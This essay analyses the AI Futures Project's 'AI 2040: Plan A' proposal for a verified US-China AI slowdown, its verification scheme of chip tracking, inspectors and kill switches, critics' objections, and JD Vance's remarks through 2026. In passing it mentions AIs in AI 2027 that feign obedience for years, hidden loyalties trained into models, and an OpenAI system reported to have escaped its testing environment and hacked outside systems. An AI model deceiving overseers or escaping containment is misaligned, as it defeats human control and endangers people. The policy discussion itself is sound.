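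Some proposals fall in between, such as IFP's suggestion of "pacing" the automation of AI research. Experts would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to shift computing power and staff from that work to deploying existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This would somewhat slow US progress on better models. But Alexander thought China was hoping to win by using AI in factories, drones and robots, and shifting resources to deployment might help the United States in that area.

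### What China could gain from a joint pause

Most people who want a pause want a joint one. Alexander quoted the campaign group Pause AI, which asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. Vance's objection does not apply to a treaty that China signs and keeps, though he could reasonably ask how anyone would know whether China was complying.

Alexander himself raised a different objection in a footnote. The United States is building AIs, while China is still trying to learn to make advanced chips. If a treaty stopped both countries from building AIs but did not restrict chip development, China could keep improving its chips and end the pause in a stronger position than it began. He thought a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, compensate the United States in some other way, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up.

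This objection is better than Vance's in one respect, because it holds even if China keeps its word. How much it matters depends on the length of the pause. A few months would make little difference, since Alexander did not expect China's chip industry to compete seriously until about 2035, but a long slowdown could use up most of the American lead in chips. In July 2026, Axios reported that Kokotajlo's group was now calling for a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so".

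## The authors' proposed agreement with China and Vance's later statements

Kokotajlo shared Vance's fear of stopping alone. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, he said he hoped leaders would make a deal instead of racing, build superintelligence more slowly, and share the benefits widely.

He did not want anyone to copy the Slowdown ending of AI 2027, which he called an "incredibly terrifying path" on which humanity gets lucky. Yet he thought a significant group of people at the AI companies were aiming for roughly that, hoping to get far enough ahead of China that they could be somewhat more cautious at the end. He preferred domestic rules, plus international agreements to apply similar rules everywhere.

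His group's tabletop exercises gave him some reason to think leaders would want a deal. He said that in probably most of them, the players wanted one quite badly because they feared misaligned AI, unemployment and each other's weapons. But each side suspected the other would sign and then run self-improving AIs in a secret data centre. The players were not real leaders, and people who volunteer to act out an AI disaster may worry about one more than most people do. Still, the exercises suggest that two governments could both want a deal and fail to reach one.

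Kokotajlo therefore wanted much more research into hardware that could verify compliance with a deal. If countries had to enforce a deal immediately, he said, they would have to shut down each other's data centres and send inspectors to check that the chips were cold. He thought it would be fairly easy to track where chips are and whether they are on, but harder to tell whether they are training a new AI or only running an old one, and harder still without exposing state secrets.

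### Plan A

The AI Futures Project spent most of the next year on its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and published it on 9 July 2026. It is another year-by-year scenario, but in this one the US government follows the group's recommendations. The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group called the proposal "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan it knew of.

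Plan A addresses a worry about the race with China that Vance shares with much of Washington, though the group did not present it as a reply to him and its announcement does not mention him. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group writes so much about the race because policymakers in Washington think in those terms, and it wants to "meet them where they are".

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options:

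| Plan | What the United States does | What China does |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Races as fast as it can | Races |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while trying to stay ahead | Races |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Slows down against its will |
| A | Develops AI slowly and openly under a verified deal | Accepts the same limits |
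| S | Shuts down AI development under a deal | Shuts down too |

Vance asked Douthat about something like Plan C, or a longer version of it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months, well below the one to two years Alexander estimated in late 2025. If the lead is that short, the United States has little time for a unilateral pause, and Vance's worry is better founded than when he voiced it.

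### How each side would check the other

Scott Alexander wrote some of Plan A but was not a co-author, and explained it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American and Chinese governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. He thought this would be easy because only a few companies design the chips, only a few factories make them, and all are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of them. The governments would then track down existing chips, most of which are in data centres the size of small cities, and trace the rest through sales records. The group estimates the governments could find 98.5 per cent. Finally, they would move almost all the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect.

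Some data centres would only answer customers' questions and would stay as private as they are now. Engineers could limit how fast the chips in these data centres exchange data, which would make them very inefficient for training new AIs. All training and research would take place in other data centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure the companies logged and published everything they did. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished AI. Outsiders could then see how a company had trained its AI, and whether it had broken the rules or given the AI a hidden loyalty to its owners.

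The checking would be cheap. In their summary of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the checking would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. But the technology is not ready, and Alexander thought getting it ready would take one or two years.

China could still hide the other 1.5 per cent of its chips. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power slows research by a factor of about three. By that estimate, a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would work about seven times more slowly than one with all of them. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

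Plan A answers one part of Vance's question well, but only for the period after China has signed. The United States would quickly find out if China was cheating on a large scale, and could start racing again before falling far behind.

### Why superintelligence arrives in 2040

The dates partly reflect the limits of verification. Alexander noted that arms control agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A hidden project would also become dangerous eventually, and better chips and methods might one day let someone train a dangerous AI on a few scattered computers. So the two countries have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

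Under the agreement, the two countries make AI more capable in steps, keeping to a shared limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on AI alignment. By about 2040, they have solved it well enough for people to trust AIs with the next step. Alexander admitted that the final date was chosen partly for the story, and said that people should wait if the AIs said they needed until 2100.

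Plan A would hardly feel like a slowdown to the people living through it. Under the plan, Americans live on a share of the wealth AI creates, and only 8 per cent of them still have jobs by 2036. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that Plan A would still carry a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. He compared it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thought every alternative was worse.

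### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A stops AI from improving its own design at high speed, but it lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the extra computing power to flammable material in a city where people are trying to control a fire. If the deal broke down, AIs could improve themselves much faster than they could have before the deal. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, credited the phrase "dry tinder" to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought.

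Forethought expects the world's computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan, and another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo estimates that a hundred times more computing power would make research about ten times faster, so a jump to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about five weeks in 2033. If the same rule held until 2040, the jump would take about four days, though nobody knows whether the rule would hold.

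Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism when Frazier put it to him, and said that the plan had a fail-safe. Each new data centre would have a kill switch that either government could use, so if the deal collapsed, the world would have roughly the computing power it had at the start. If governments did not trust the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them, though their owners would presumably destroy them first.

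The fail-safe would probably be most reliable in the first years. By the mid-2030s, most of the economy would run on these data centres, and Kokotajlo accepted that destroying them would crash it. A government might hesitate to do that on suspicion alone, which would give the other side time to race. Davidson's objection therefore still has some merit. It matters for Vance's question because a deal that collapsed in 2036 could put the United States in a more dangerous race than the one it had left.

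### Getting China and Washington to agree

Alexander thought China might sign because its leaders have much the same worries about AI as Americans do, and because they are losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The second reason is quite convincing, but it is also why Americans might refuse.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would give China access to American methods, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept the United States firmly ahead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China down. Better verification would not help, he argues, because the two sides would be disagreeing about what they wanted, not about whether the other was cheating.

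*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how governments could see and destroy each other's computing power, but saying almost nothing about how they would decide which uses to allow. The first two criticisms Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* were that America would never carry out the plan and that China wouldn't either.

Kokotajlo came to regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. He told Lawfare that he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, because there was plenty of demand for this at home and a working system would make it easier to bring China in. He expected China hawks to insist on the opposite order. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he replied that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the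 United States would slow China too.

This is the closest Kokotajlo has come to answering Vance directly. If Chinese companies mostly copy American ones, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone than Vance feared. But it would still lose some, because China could keep catching up in the meantime, and Kokotajlo did not say how much China would slow down.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the group was reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. He would rather tell policymakers that nobody can win such a race, because the winner would lose control of its own AIs. Kokotajlo said that Ngo might be right. Marcus and Gyges had said something similar about AI 2027 a year earlier.

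### The odds

Kokotajlo did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. When he spoke to Lawfare on 3 August 2026, he had just raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 per cent and cut the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. He made these changes after an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July and hacked into outside systems. A petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, also encouraged him. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition.

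The change of three percentage points is small, and the number is largely a guess. The fall in Plan D is more interesting because it means Kokotajlo thought some kind of slowdown had become more likely, though not necessarily one with China. His reasons concerned companies and their staff rather than anyone in the White House. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

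### Vance in September 2026

Vance talked about AI more often in 2026, usually about its effects on people's lives and beliefs. In June, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported him saying that the possible use of AI for mass surveillance frightened him. He also told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

In early September, the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked Vance about the end times. Vance said there was "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, Axios reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and called asking an AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He had expressed a similar worry about teenagers and chatbots in Rome, in much milder language. Axios reported no comments from him about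 AI 2027, loss of control or China.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that people could lose control of AI and that companies should slow down. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), he called for independent oversight of AI development, industry-wide regulation and a global consensus on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump dismissed the warnings, saying that whoever won in AI would win overall.

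Reporters asked Vance about this on 14 September. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) also quoted him as saying that Americans should not be scared of anything. iFeng, citing CBS, added that he wanted the United States to stay in the lead. Neither report says that he mentioned AI 2027 or China by name, or that he responded to Amodei's warning about loss of control.

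Vance had some reason to be suspicious. Large companies can often bear the cost of regulation better than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep out competitors. But this is a poor objection to Plan A, which would force the leading companies to publish their methods and let rivals catch up. Vance might like that part. According to an undated summary by Newsquawk, a financial news service, he said the biggest risk from AI was a "hyper-monopolist" that dominated the technology and influenced the government. Kokotajlo ranks the concentration of power as his second-biggest worry, after loss of control.

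On 29 September, Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The next day, IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported the Vice President's remarks after a White House meeting with technology leaders. Vance complained of "doomerism" about AI in general, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". He said many Americans imagined Skynet, with machines seizing nuclear weapons and robots killing people, and that this was "just not gonna happen". He worried more about hackers using AI and careless companies selling products that hurt people. To deal with these, he wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before trying anything new.

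Here Vance did mention loss of control, but he dismissed it without giving a reason. In Rome, Douthat had asked him to leave Skynet aside, but this time Vance raised it himself. Killer robots are also easier to dismiss than the danger in AI 2027, where the AIs pretend to be obedient for years. His remedies would do little about that danger, because liability law works after someone has been harmed, and competition between companies is much of what drives the race in the scenario. IANS reported no mention of AI 2027 or China.

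### The speech at Samford University

Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December, a month after Republicans lost the midterm elections. He warned that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which collects coverage from many outlets. He seemed much gloomier about jobs than he had been in the Rome interview. He also complained that the people who make nearly every powerful AI are "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive". He said the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history unless new laws protected free speech.

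Semblen's summary includes nothing about AI 2027, loss of control or China. In May 2025, Vance feared that Chinese AI would enslave Americans. By December 2026, he was talking about American AI and blaming people in California.

### The hopes of May 2025

Mowshowitz had read Vance's answer in Rome as an opening bid for a joint pause. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies said that a slowdown was needed, and Amodei wanted international agreement on it. Vance questioned the companies' motives and said that the United States should stay ahead, but did not ask whether China would take part. His response is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading and suggests that China was never Vance's only objection to slowing down.

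The more modest hope, that Vance would keep thinking about AI, has held up better. He has returned to the subject repeatedly, often critically, and has sounded less optimistic about it than Trump. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, doubted his sincerity, calling his position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. Galbraith was writing about electoral politics rather than AI safety, but a likely presidential candidate has reason to express voters' unease about AI without promising to slow it down.

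Kokotajlo has made no known comment on Vance's September or December remarks, and his estimate of 18 per cent came before them. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, wrote that anyone who disagrees should not want Plan A and should say so plainly. This may explain Vance's position better than any theory about China. Vance has never said whether he expects superintelligence. If he doesn't expect it, a promise from China to pause would give him little reason to pause too.
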